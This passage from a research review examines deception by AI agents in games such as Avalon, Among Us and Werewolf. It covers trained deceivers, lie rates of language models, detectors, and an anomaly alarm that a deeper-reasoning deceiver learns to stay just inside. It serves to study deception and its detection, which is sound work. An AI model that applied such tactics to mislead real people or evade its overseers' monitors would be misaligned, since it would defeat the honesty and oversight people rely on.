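| | Own view, k = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | | 0.2 |
| | Own view, k = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | | 0.9 |
| | Own view, k = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | | 1.4 |
| Rescue the General, red's win rate | Own view, k = 1 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 1.0 |
| | Own view, k = 3 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | | 0.7 |
| | Own view, k = 5 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | | -0.8 |
| CoinGame, red's return | Own view, k = 1 | -5.000 ± 0.251 | -4.960 ± 0.147 | -0.1 |
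| | Own view, k = 3 | -5.013 ± 0.195 | | -0.2 |
| | Own view, k = 5 | -4.227 ± 0.848 | | 0.9 |

Only the two Avalon results with estimated views are clear. Their six runs had win rates between 0.49 and 0.65, while the best of the three PPO runs reached 0.40. The versions with estimated views fell behind the others early in training and overtook them later, so a shorter experiment might have favoured PPO.

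Sane and colleagues also claim that D-BOS strongly outperforms PPO in Avalon when it uses its own view and looks at least three steps ahead, and that this proves the need for planning over several steps. Gaps of 0.9 and 1.4 standard errors are too small to prove that. Looking one step ahead gave the best result, although its lead over three steps is also within the margin of error.

Even the best Spy was not especially strong. This version of Avalon has no Merlin, and Carminati and colleagues' exact solution implies that the best possible Spies would win about 70% of such games, though the game they solved has different rules for rejected proposals. The PPO Spies won about half that often, so they had plenty of room to improve by means other than deception.

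In Rescue the General, the average win rate of 0.205 probably depends on one unusually good run. If there were three runs, win rates of 0.07, 0.07 and 0.48 would produce almost exactly the reported average and error. The drop to 0.066 at k = 5 is only one standard error. In CoinGame, two of the three versions did slightly worse than PPO.

Even the clear result is hard to interpret, because each Spy faced only the Resistance players it had trained with. D-BOS could have reached a win rate of 0.557 by producing a better Spy or a weaker Resistance. Swapping the Spies between the two groups of opponents would help distinguish these explanations.

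## When one agent reasons more deeply than another

In the D-BOS experiments, both sides trained together, so players could learn to recognise a deceptive opponent by meeting it often. Alon and colleagues study an observer that has only one game to work out what its opponent is like, and the opponent reasons one level deeper than the observer.

An agent at level k of the cognitive hierarchy explains other agents' behaviour with models at level k − 1. An opponent at level k + 1 has a model of the level-k agent. To represent that opponent, the level-k agent would need a model that contained the agent itself and all the models it was using, which is impossible in a finite hierarchy. The opponent can simulate the level-k agent, predict what each action would lead that agent to believe, and choose the action with the best result.

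The observer can't represent the opponent's reasoning, but it may not need to. A blue soldier in Rescue the General can learn from experience that red soldiers hang back without knowing why. The limit matters only if none of the observer's models predicts what the deeper opponent does.

### The sender who seems random

In the 12-round ultimatum game described earlier, the sender offers a share of one unit of money in steps of 0.1. The level-0 receiver considers three kinds of sender. A random sender makes all 11 possible offers equally often. The other two are threshold senders, who gain only from what they keep above a threshold of 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other.

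Threshold senders usually start near zero, offer more after a refusal, and repeat an offer once the receiver has accepted it. A receiver who recognises a threshold sender therefore refuses low offers until the sender will go no higher. The receiver has no reason to refuse a random sender. A level-1 sender, who also has a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, can therefore take away the receiver's bargaining power by pretending to be random.

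Threshold senders choose an offer a with a probability proportional to e<sup>(1 − a − threshold)/0.1</sup>, if they use the same amount of randomness as the receiver. The threshold cancels out when the probabilities are normalised, so both kinds open in the same way. They offer 0 with probability 0.63, and each extra tenth is 2.7 times less likely. Suppose the receiver starts with equal beliefs in the three kinds, and the level-1 sender opens with 0.5 and then offers 0.1. (The prior and the offers are invented for the example.)

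| | Probability if random | Probability for each threshold sender | Belief that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | | | 0.33 |
| Offer of 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.91 |
| Offer of 0.1 after the receiver accepts 0.5 | 0.091 | 0 | 1 |
| Any later offer | 0.091 | already ruled out | 1 |

An opening offer of 0 would have lowered the receiver's belief that the sender is random to 0.07. Cutting the offer from 0.5 to 0.1 instead raises that belief, because threshold senders never lower an offer. From then on, the sender can offer as little as it likes.

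A random sender could behave in any way, but it would make eleven offers in a row of 0.2 or less only about once in 1.6 million games. The receiver still concludes that the sender is random, because Bayes' rule only divides belief among the available explanations and the others have already been ruled out. If the receiver had not considered random senders, the cut would have been impossible under every explanation it had, and it would at least have known that something was wrong.

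The 5% belief floor described earlier would help a little, because repeating the same low offer twice would bring the belief in a threshold sender back above 0.8. Threshold senders repeat accepted offers, and random ones seldom do. But the sender could avoid this by switching between 0.1 and 0.2.

In the simulations, the receiver considered random the sender's most likely type throughout the game. The level-1 sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when its threshold was 0.5. A random sender keeps 0.5 per round on average, so this would mean the level-1 sender kept about 0.70 per round at the lower threshold and 0.85 at the higher one.

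### Checking whether any explanation fits

Alon and colleagues' defence, ℵ-IPOMDP, adds an alarm to the interactive POMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). The receiver still can't represent a deeper sender, but it can notice that nobody it knows about would behave like this. In each round, it runs the following checks on every kind of sender:

1. It simulates many games against that kind of sender, up to the current round.
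2. It compresses each simulated list of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive lists shrink more than varied ones. The real list must shrink by a typical amount.
3. It adds up its earnings in each simulated game. Its real earnings must be typical too.
4. If either check fails, it rules out that kind of sender for the rest of the game.

Two settings, δ for compression and ω for earnings, determine what counts as typical. With ω = 0.1, real earnings must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated ones. Earnings above this range also fail the check, although the designers could change the check to reject only low earnings.

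The alarm goes off when the receiver has ruled out every kind of sender. The receiver then stops relying on its beliefs and refuses every remaining offer, a policy that game theorists call a grim trigger. This costs the receiver money as well, so it is mainly useful as a threat. The level-1 sender can simulate the receiver, including the alarm, so it knows in advance what will set the alarm off. If the sender did not know about the alarm, the receiver would just end up with nothing instead of small offers.

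When Alon and colleagues added the alarm, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make them more generous. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender eventually set off the alarm by repeating itself too much. With both settings at 0.3, the sender with the low threshold set it off sooner.

### False alarms and adaptation

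By itself, the earnings check limits how much a sender can take. If the receiver accepts every offer, its earnings from a random sender over 12 rounds average 6, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The table uses a normal approximation to show what different values of ω would then allow.

| ω | Typical earnings after 12 rounds | Lowest average offer that passes | Gain per round for a sender with threshold 0.5 | Random senders who fail in the last round |
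|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 to 7.8 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 4.6 to 7.4 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 60% |

At ω = 0.3, the deceiver has to be nearly as generous as a real random sender, but most real random senders also fail the receiver's check. Even more of them fail over the whole game, because the receiver checks every round and never reinstates a sender it has ruled out.

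Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of δ and ω and found the same conflict. Strict settings made the receiver mistake random senders for deceivers and refuse their offers. Random senders don't respond to refusals, so the receiver lost money and gained nothing. A deceiver with a threshold of 0.5 complied only when the settings were lenient, because complying with stricter ones would have meant making offers at a loss. Against a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1, some combinations cost the receiver little compared with having no alarm, while others cost it more than half its earnings. No combination was best against all three senders.

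A smaller gap between the players' earnings is therefore a poor measure of success. If the receiver refuses everything, the gap is zero, but the receiver earns nothing. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may be fairer but less lucrative, and that the deeper sender learns a new deception that stays just inside the limits. They compare this to Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The alarm makes a sender give up some of its gains if it is to look random, but doesn't make it reveal itself.

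The alarm can also go off without any deception, either because the receiver is slightly wrong about how threshold senders behave or because the sender is erratic. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of fit, so that the receiver could respond less drastically to weak evidence.

### Calling a bluff

They also tried the alarm in a zero-sum game between two players, Row and Column. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and Row may know which. They play 12 rounds with the same table and see each other's moves, but learn the payoffs only at the end. Column pays Row the amount shown:

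| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, Row plays top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, Row plays bottom | 4 | 0 | -2 |
| Second table, Row plays top | 0 | 4 | -2 |
| Second table, Row plays bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the first table is in force and Row knows it. A naive Row, at level -1, assumes that Column moves at random. Top then earns 2 on average and bottom 0.67, so Row plays top. Column, at level 0, takes this as a sign of the first table and plays M, which costs nothing. (The paper's prose swaps L and M here, but its payoffs are the ones above.)

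A level-1 Row opens with bottom, as a naive player would under the second table. This deceives Column into playing L, which loses Column 4 points. The gap between their rewards averaged 7 points, close to the maximum of 8 for a single round.

A level-2 Column recognizes the bluff and plays R, so Row loses 2 whenever it plays bottom. Row can't represent a Column that knows about the bluff, so it attributes R to random error and keeps bluffing.

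In this game, the alarm protects Row, the agent that started the deception. Row notices that the gullible Column it expects would hardly ever play R. The alarm compares how often Column makes each move with how often Row expects it, since Row can't see its earnings. Once the alarm goes off, Row plays the move with the best worst case. Top earns at least 0 and bottom can lose 2, so Row goes back to top, Column replies with M, and neither gains anything.

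### A sceptical seller

The level-2 Column did not need an alarm because it could represent the bluff. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) follows this kind of defence up to level 3 in a game between a buyer and a seller.

The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, losing one point for each step. The seller sees the choice and the distances but not how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then prices both fruits, and the buyer has to buy one. The two distances add up to 10. The buyer's two values also add up to 10, and so do the two prices. No reward depends directly on what the seller believes.

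Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and worth 1 to the buyer, and the orange is 8 steps away and worth 9. Without any randomness in the choices, the two possible first moves work out as follows against a level-0 seller, who assumes that the buyer is naive:

| First choice | Gain from the first choice | What the seller concludes | Price of the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
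| Orange | 9 − 8 = 1 | The orange is worth at least 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Apple | 1 − 2 = −1 | The apple is worth at least 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A naive buyer picks the orange, while a level-1 buyer eats an apple it doesn't much want. It loses two points now but saves three later. In the simulations, the level-1 buyer always took a fruit that was very close, whatever it preferred. It was also less willing to walk far. It went to an apple 7 steps away more than half the time only if the apple was worth at least about 7.5, compared with 7 for a naive buyer.

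A level-2 seller knows all this, so if the buyer picks a very close fruit, the seller learns nothing and prices both fruits the same. A buyer who walks a long way must want the fruit strongly, so that choice becomes stronger evidence than before. In the example, a level-1 buyer would walk 8 steps only for an orange worth at least 9.5, and the seller could charge nearly that much.

The level-3 buyer can do little to deceive the seller, because the seller ignores easy choices and walking far to create a false impression isn't worthwhile. It mostly acted like the level-1 buyer, apart from small ruses when the fruits were about equally far away. Alon and colleagues measured how much the buyer's first choice revealed about its preferences, using mutual information, which Strouse and colleagues had built into their agents' reward. The level-1 buyer revealed less than the naive one even though nothing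 rewarded it for secrecy, and the level-3 buyer could not reduce the information much further.

### Diminishing returns

Aitchison and colleagues stopped at second-order theory of mind because of simulations by de Weerd and colleagues, which used four competitive games, including repeated rock-paper-scissors. A player of order 0 expects the opponent to repeat her most frequent recent moves. At each higher order, a player also predicts the opponent's move by imagining being in the place of an opponent one order lower.

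Suppose a player keeps choosing rock. An opponent of order 0 replies with paper, so a player of order 1 switches to scissors. An opponent of order 2 predicts this and chooses rock, and a player of order 3 answers with paper. The moves repeat after three steps, so an agent that reasons very deeply can make the same move as one that reasons very little.

Players could reason at less than their full depth. They kept a confidence level for each order and raised an order's level only when it predicted the opponent's move and every lower order had failed to. An order-2 player could therefore learn to treat a simple opponent as simple.

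Players of order 1 and order 2 clearly beat opponents one order below them in 20-round matches, with results averaged over 500 matches for each setting. Order 3 beat order 2 only narrowly, and lost on average when it learned quickly and its opponent slowly. Order 4 had no advantage over order 3, and the faster learner usually won.

De Weerd and colleagues suspected that having only three moves might cause this, so they also tried a version with five. Order 3 did better there against opponents who never learned, but its lead over order 2 was still small. The other two games, one of them a bidding game that requires planning ahead, followed the same overall pattern. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) again found diminishing returns above order 2 in a later simulation of trading, described in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*.

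These results make it reasonable to stop at second-order reasoning in Rescue the General, but they don't test that limit in the game itself. Players in rock-paper-scissors see every move, whereas a red soldier also has to estimate what blue has seen, and errors in that estimate could make deeper reasoning either more valuable or less reliable. In the buyer-seller game, the gains levelled off for a different reason: the sceptical seller had already blocked most of the profitable lies.

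Deeper reasoning can also hurt an agent when its opponent is simpler than expected. Alon and colleagues' agents can't fall back to shallower reasoning as de Weerd and colleagues' agents can. A level-2 seller always assumes that it faces a level-1 buyer, so when a naive buyer picks a nearby apple because it likes apples, the seller ignores this honest evidence of the buyer's preference. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports simulations in which overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them and lost rewards as a result.

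### How people design and detect lies

People may avoid some of these errors by allowing for opponents who reason to different depths. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) models a liar and a lie detector this way. Each player considers that the other may be guessing at random, thinking one step ahead or thinking further, and chooses the best response to that mixture. The proportions in the mixture follow a Poisson distribution. Researchers usually adjust this distribution to fit human behaviour, so a good fit would not show how many steps people take.

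In their experiment, the sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. Both players can see the proportions in the box, but only the sender sees the draw. In one version, the sender scores a point for each red marble reported and the receiver scores a point for each blue one. If the receiver calls a report a lie and is right, the receiver gets 5 points and the sender loses 5. If the accusation is wrong, the receiver loses 5 points.

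Let k be the number of red marbles reported and p the probability that the report is false. Accepting earns the receiver 10 − k, and rejecting earns 5p + (1 − p)(5 − k) on average. Rejecting is better only if

p > 5 / k

A report of 10 is worth challenging if the chance that it is a lie is more than 50%, and a report of 7 if that chance is more than 71%. A report of 5 or less is never worth challenging. Whether to challenge also depends on the contents of the box. The chance of drawing exactly seven red marbles is 20% if the box is 80% red, 12% if it is half red, and less than 0.1% if it is 20% red. A sender who considers how the receiver thinks should therefore tell smaller lies when red marbles are rare.

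The analysis covered 212 students, who played 100 rounds each and alternated between the two roles. They thought they were playing another person, but the opponent was a computer. People lied more often when the truth was worse for them. When red marbles earned them points, each additional red marble drawn reduced the odds of a lie by about a quarter. They adjusted the size of their lies and their suspicion of their opponent's reports to the proportions in the box and the players' incentives.

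This is evidence against some simpler explanations. If people just added a comfortable amount to the truth, the contents of the box would not affect their lies. If they thought receivers accused people at random, they should always tell the biggest lie possible. Participants received no feedback on individual reports after the practice rounds, so they had little chance to learn these adjustments by trial and error.

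A sender might still shrink a lie because it sounds implausible to the sender, without thinking about the receiver. Oey and colleagues' second experiment distinguishes this from reasoning about the receiver by giving the audience beliefs that the sender knows are false. Senders fitted their lies to those beliefs, which required them to represent another person's false belief, as in the Sally-Anne test, and use it to choose what to say.

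In the marble game, receivers can compare a report with what they know about the box and about what the sender stands to gain, which may explain their success. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* notes that people are generally poor at detecting deception, and one theory is that they assume others are telling the truth. But Oey and colleagues point out that most earlier studies asked people to spot lies from facial expressions, pauses and other weak cues.

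## Belief manipulation in games played by language models

Bayes' rule is much harder to apply to a language model playing Werewolf, which can say anything, than to a sender in Oey and colleagues' marble game, who had eleven possible reports.

The rule needs the probability that each role would take the observed action. A language model assigns a probability to a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each calculated from the text before it. Anyone with a copy of the speaker's model could calculate how likely a Werewolf and a Villager would each be to say "I saw Red in Storage". But "Red was in Storage when I came in" means the same thing and has a different probability. An observer needs the total probability of all the sentences with that meaning, and there are too many to list.

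Researchers either ask the observing model what it believes or have a separate program estimate a belief from the events of the game, rather than writing down a policy for what a player in each role would say.

### Rewarding helpful messages

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains speakers by asking listeners for their beliefs. The models play the crew in a text version of Among Us. One player is an impostor who kills crewmates, and the crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting the impostor. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice, in random order, and then everyone votes. All the crewmates start as copies of RWKV, a language model that handles very long texts well. This matters because one player's record of a game can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Before training, the model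 often voted out the wrong player.

A reward for winning does little to teach a model which of its remarks was useful. The program therefore polls the crewmates before the discussion and after every message, asking whom they would eject if they had to vote immediately. The answers have no effect on the game, but training uses them in two ways:

1. As a listener, each crewmate learns to name the true impostor after every message.
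2. As a speaker, each crewmate earns a reward when its message makes the other crewmates more certain of the true impostor.

The second reward is nearly a mirror image of BBM's deception bonus:

| | BBM's bonus | Reward for crewmates' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that counts | What observers think the actor's own role is | Whom the other crewmates think the impostor is |
| Direction rewarded | Away from the truth | Towards the truth |
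| Source of the belief | The actor's own estimate | The listeners' answers to a poll |

The reward uses the listeners' real answers, so a speaker cannot gain reward from mistakes in its own model of them, as a red soldier could. Unlike red, which always knows its own role, the speaker doesn't know the right answer, so a lucky accusation can receive as much reward as a well-founded one. Over many games, though, a crewmate that guesses will often push its listeners toward the wrong answer.

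The two rewards also differ in how long they can last. BBM's raw bonus cannot stay positive on average once blue has learned red's current policy, but a crewmate can keep earning its reward from listeners who understand it perfectly.

Crews trained this way won about twice as often as crews trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times their size. They learned to accuse suspects and support the accusations with evidence, without seeing any human games. Sarkar and colleagues found that the crew's strategy also held up against impostors that adapted to it. Giving the impostor the negative of this reward would be close to a deception bonus for sentences, but their study concentrates on the crew.

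*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) presents an arena for training models in several games at once. The arena turns conversations into rewards for reading other players and for influencing the group's decisions, and it can assign these rewards to particular players, roles or sides. A player can influence the group towards a false conclusion, so rewarding influence could suit a Werewolf as well as a Villager.

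### Giving players an outside estimate

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, left the language model unchanged and gave it a belief calculated by a separate program. Nine copies of one model, deepseek-chat, played Werewolf as three Werewolves, a Seer, a Witch who can poison someone, a Hunter and three Villagers. For each player, the program keeps a probability for every role that every other player might have. After a public claim, a vote or a death, it updates each probability b on the log-odds scale:

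new log-odds of b = old log-odds of b + w × d × c

Here w is the weight of that kind of event, d is the direction it points for the role in question, and c is how credible the observer finds the source. The earlier Bayesian calculation also added a number to the log-odds after every action, but that number came from the two roles' policies. Here the designers chose the values by hand and do not claim that the results are well calibrated.

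Suppose that a Villager initially gives each of the other eight players a 0.375 chance of being a Werewolf, and that w × d is 1 for an accusation. (These weights are invented.) An accuser with a credibility of 0.8 raises the target's probability to 0.57, while one with 0.2 raises it only to 0.42.

Each player's prompt included a summary of these beliefs, such as its top suspects, in one condition and had the same structure without the beliefs in the other. Both conditions were run for 200 games with the same random seeds. The good side won 20.5% of games without the beliefs and 39% with them. The outcome changed in the good side's favour for 58 seeds and against it for 21, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain may be smaller than these results suggest, because the good side won only 30 of 100 games when the belief condition was repeated with more games running at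 once.

It is hard to say why the beliefs helped. When only the good side received them, it won 25% of its games, and when only the Werewolves did, the good side won 31%. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence against the obvious explanation, that beliefs help players find Werewolves. The gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the true order could easily be the reverse. But the good side clearly did better when everybody had beliefs than when it alone did. The Werewolves already know who their teammates are, and a list of suspects that names those teammates may make them play worse.

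The Witch's use of poison may explain some of the extra wins. Without beliefs, she poisoned someone in 29 games, and the victim was innocent in 22 of them. With beliefs, she poisoned someone in 11 games, and the victim was innocent in four. She poisoned seven Werewolves in each condition, so the beliefs seem to have reduced her wrong guesses without reducing her correct ones. But even if every avoided mistake had saved a game, that would explain only 18 of the 37 extra wins.

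Gao and colleagues proposed but did not run a condition in which the beliefs are shuffled among players. It would show whether the content of the beliefs matters or whether a paragraph about suspicion is enough to change how the model plays.

### How accusations change beliefs

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how single messages change a model's beliefs about other players. The researchers had language models play 200 seven-player games of Werewolf and selected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. For each message, they showed the game so far to a model in the position of a surviving village player. The model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). It then read the message and, with its earlier ratings in view, reported how far each belief had shifted, again from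 −3 to +3.

The researchers tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 120 billion parameters. In a preliminary experiment, they added six closed models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Before the message, models in every size group rated true wolves as more suspicious than true villagers. The gap grew from 0.8 steps for the smallest models to about 1.3 for open models above 10 billion parameters and 2.0 for the closed models.

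The table shows the average shifts when the accuser was really on the wolf team. Positive numbers mean more suspicion.

| Observing model | Target, if the model trusted the accuser | Target, if it distrusted the accuser | Accuser, if trusted | Accuser, if distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.30 | −0.58 | −0.56 |
| 5 to 9 billion | 1.18 | 0.26 | −0.73 | −0.71 |
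| 10 to 29 billion | 0.97 | 0.15 | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| 30 to 120 billion | 1.00 | −0.12 | −0.43 | 0.47 |
| Six closed models | 0.81 | −0.62 | −0.55 | 0.87 |

When a trusted wolf accused another player, all of the models became more suspicious of the target and less suspicious of the wolf. Across the open models, an accusation from a trusted wolf raised suspicion of the target by 0.96 steps, compared with 0.94 for one from a trusted villager.

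Yang and colleagues conclude that the open models still struggle to combine what a message says with how far they trust its source. The equal shifts are weak evidence for that, because a Bayesian who trusted both speakers equally would respond equally to the same words from each. A player who trusts a wolf doesn't know that the speaker is a wolf, and an accusation from a probable villager is some evidence. If the models are making a mistake, it is in how much they already trusted the speaker or in overlooking clues in the message itself.

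The models' responses to accusers they distrusted are more revealing. The two wolves know each other, so a wolf has little reason to accuse its partner, and an accusation from a probable wolf is some evidence that the target is innocent. The closed models and the largest open ones became less suspicious of the target. Models below 10 billion parameters became more suspicious of the target and more trusting of the probable wolf.

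Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may adjust its ratings too little because it sees its earlier ones. The rating steps are also not probabilities, so nobody can use them to calculate an update ratio or to compare a wolf's success with a red soldier's bonus.

### What impostors say

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, looked at the speaker's side. They ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with four to eight players, all of them Llama 3.2, a model that Meta released in 2024. The prompts told each player its role, its objectives and the rules. A version of Gemini then sorted deceptive statements into three types:

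| Type | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague or noncommittal statements that mislead while remaining technically true | 91.2% |
| Falsification | Statements that the speaker knows to be false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaving out relevant facts | 0.7% |
| Missing or unclassifiable | | 6.0% |

In a typical equivocation, a player admits it was near Storage earlier but says it didn't really see what happened. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies and leaves vagueness as a low-risk alternative. That is plausible, but the study doesn't compare the model with one that lacks such training. Equivocation is the most common type for both crewmates and impostors. Crewmates have little to hide, so the model may just talk vaguely in meetings whatever its role.

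The labels were fairly consistent. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, and the human coders agreed with each other on 73%. But a reader cannot recognise a plausible lie about a location without knowing where the speaker was. Milkowski and Weninger do not describe checking statements against the game's records, so the 2.2% may leave out plausible lies.

Equivocation didn't help players win. The mix of deception types was similar in games won and lost, and the number of deceptive statements of each type did not predict the winner. Players equivocated more in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to growing suspicion. Those games also tend to have more meetings, and therefore more statements of every kind.

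These results describe one older model and may not hold for current ones.

### Telling lies from mistakes

When an impostor makes a false statement, it may be lying, or it may have lost track of the game. Crewmates have little reason to lie, so their false statements give an idea of how often models get things wrong by mistake.

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that makes this comparison possible. Five Geese and one Duck, the impostor, move around a ship with ten rooms. Each player sees a map, a picture of its current surroundings and a written summary. The program records each player's location at every step. GPT-5.5 breaks each statement in a meeting into separate claims, such as "I saw Diana in Security", and a fixed procedure checks them against the record. A human reviewer agreed with 199 of 200 claims and verdicts.

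GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 played 270 games in nine settings. Across all settings, an average of 15.1% of the Geese's (the crew's) checkable claims about where they had been or whom they had seen were false. The abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the strongest agent's rate. The rate was 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, 16.4% for GPT-5.5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 won the most games as the crew, although it made false claims more often than Claude Opus 4.7.

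In games among copies of GPT-5.5, a Goose claimed to have seen Diana alive and watched her leave for another room, and a Duck claimed to have passed Eve alive in Security. Diana and Eve were already dead. The record contradicts both claims in the same way, but Yuan and colleagues class the first as a hallucination and the second as a deception, because only the Duck's role gave it something to gain.

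They report that 22.1% of the Duck's checkable claims were false and call this the deception rate, but some of those claims must be ordinary mistakes. The published averages make it hard to say how many. In most settings, the Duck's shares of true and false claims add up to well under 100%, apparently because games in which the Duck made no checkable claim count as zero. In three settings the shares do add up to nearly 100%:

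| Geese | Duck | Geese's untrue claims | Duck's untrue claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 23.8% |

The Duck's claims were untrue only four to eight percentage points more often than the Geese's. If the Duck makes honest mistakes as often as the Geese do, most of its untrue claims are mistakes. This estimate is rough, since different models played the two sides and the Duck may remember the game better or worse than the Geese. It also leaves out misleading statements that are true or too vague to check.

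The rates also depend on which model extracts the claims. When Claude Opus 4.7 extracted them from the games among copies of GPT-5.5, the Geese's rate of false spatial claims rose from 12.4% to 21.4%, and the Duck's deception rate rose from 20.5% to 30%. Comparisons between players are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

Yuan and colleagues also describe the Ducks' lies as crude, because only 1.3% of their false claims were near misses. They count a claim as a near miss only if it exaggerates how long something was true, such as a Duck saying it was in a room "the whole time" when it was there only briefly. An invented sighting would count as crude, even though it might be an excellent lie if no other player could contradict it, since the players can't see the game record. In meetings where the Duck made a provably false claim, the Geese ejected it 75% of the time.

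These figures are not comparable with Llama 3.2's 2.2%, which is the share of its deceptive statements that were outright lies. Yuan and colleagues count only claims they can check, which excludes most equivocation. The instructions also differ, since the Ducks' prompt told them to prepare a cover story and claim to have done tasks. The two studies therefore cannot show whether newer models lie more readily than Llama 3.2.

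### Training a detector

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to detect deception by reasoning about what a suspect wants others to believe. They generated 250 simplified games of Avalon, each with three Good players, two Evil ones and no Merlin. In each round, a language model wrote a remark that followed an assigned tactic for every player except one, the Investigator. The 37 tactics include "Hard lying" for Evil players and "Honest mistake" for Good ones, so the designers know which false statements are lies.

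For each round, the data also contain a trace of the Investigator's reasoning. The Investigator argues for each player being Good and for the same player being Evil, then gives a level of suspicion and says what the player believes. For strong suspects, the Investigator adds what the player wants it to believe. After one failed mission, for instance, the Investigator infers that a suspect is counting on ambiguity to delay an accusation. The trace ends with a remark to the group and a verdict.

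Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to imitate these traces. They then had it produce 16 answers to each prompt and reinforced the highest-scoring ones, with the score based partly on whether the verdict was correct. They tested it on 25 new games from the same generator. They counted a game as solved if the final verdict named exactly the two Evil players, which random guessing would do in about four of the 25 games.

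| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |
| Trained on traces, average of three runs | 16 |
| Trained on traces and tactic labels, one run | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

The two trained rows use the better of two sets of rewards. Keeping up with Claude Opus 5.5 is impressive for such a small model, but with 25 games the differences at the top mean little. The trained model also had the advantage of training on 225 games from the same generator. The generator's designers had decided which tactics each side could use, so the model may have learned their rules for how Evil players talk.

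The results on 20 games played by people are mixed. In round-by-round scoring, every trained version identified Evil players better than the untrained model. But the detector that did best on the simulated games gave a fully correct final verdict in only seven of the human games, while the untrained model did so in four or eight, depending on the prompt.

The experiments also don't show that reasoning about nested beliefs helped. All the trained versions learned from traces that contain such beliefs, so there is no version trained without them for comparison. The training prompts also included the correct traces from earlier rounds, and repeating the verdict from the previous correct trace would solve 18 of the 25 test games. In the tests, the detector had only its own earlier traces, so if it had learned to copy verdicts, it would repeat its early mistakes.

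### Stated beliefs and actions

A model's stated beliefs may not determine its vote. Sarkar and colleagues largely avoid this problem by treating how a model would vote as its belief. If a crewmate would vote for Green with probability 0.6, they take it to believe with probability 0.6 that Green is the impostor. This works for crewmates, who want to eject the impostor, but not for an impostor, who knows the answer and votes for somebody else.

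Yang and colleagues asked models to rate their beliefs on a scale but did not check whether the models' votes matched those ratings. A model could report much more suspicion of a player after an accusation and still vote as it would have without the accusation.

Gao and colleagues compared beliefs with actions. When everyone received the program's estimates, players targeted the program's top suspect in only 21% of the relevant decisions. This figure is low partly because it combines the two teams. The match rate was 37% when only the good side received estimates and 9% when only the Werewolves did, and a Werewolf has good reasons not to target its teammates. Pressing players harder to follow the estimates raised the match rate only from 25% to 28%, and the good side won no more often. But because the estimates came from a separate program, a player who ignored the top suspect may have been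 acting on a different belief of its own.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking a copy of the player for its beliefs just before a vote, so that the question could not influence the player itself. They could then change one accusation in the game's history and see whether the stated belief and the vote both changed. If only the stated belief changed, a speaker trained to change listeners' stated beliefs could earn its reward without changing how anyone votes.

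BBM has the same weakness, even though its agents don't talk. Separate modules produce blue's predictions and its actions, so a red soldier can earn the bonus by changing blue's predictions even if its actions stay the same.

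## When changing a belief counts as deceiving

It is not obvious that a red soldier has deceived anyone if it changes blue's predictions but not blue's actions. The answer depends on the definition of deception. Five definitions show how widely they differ:

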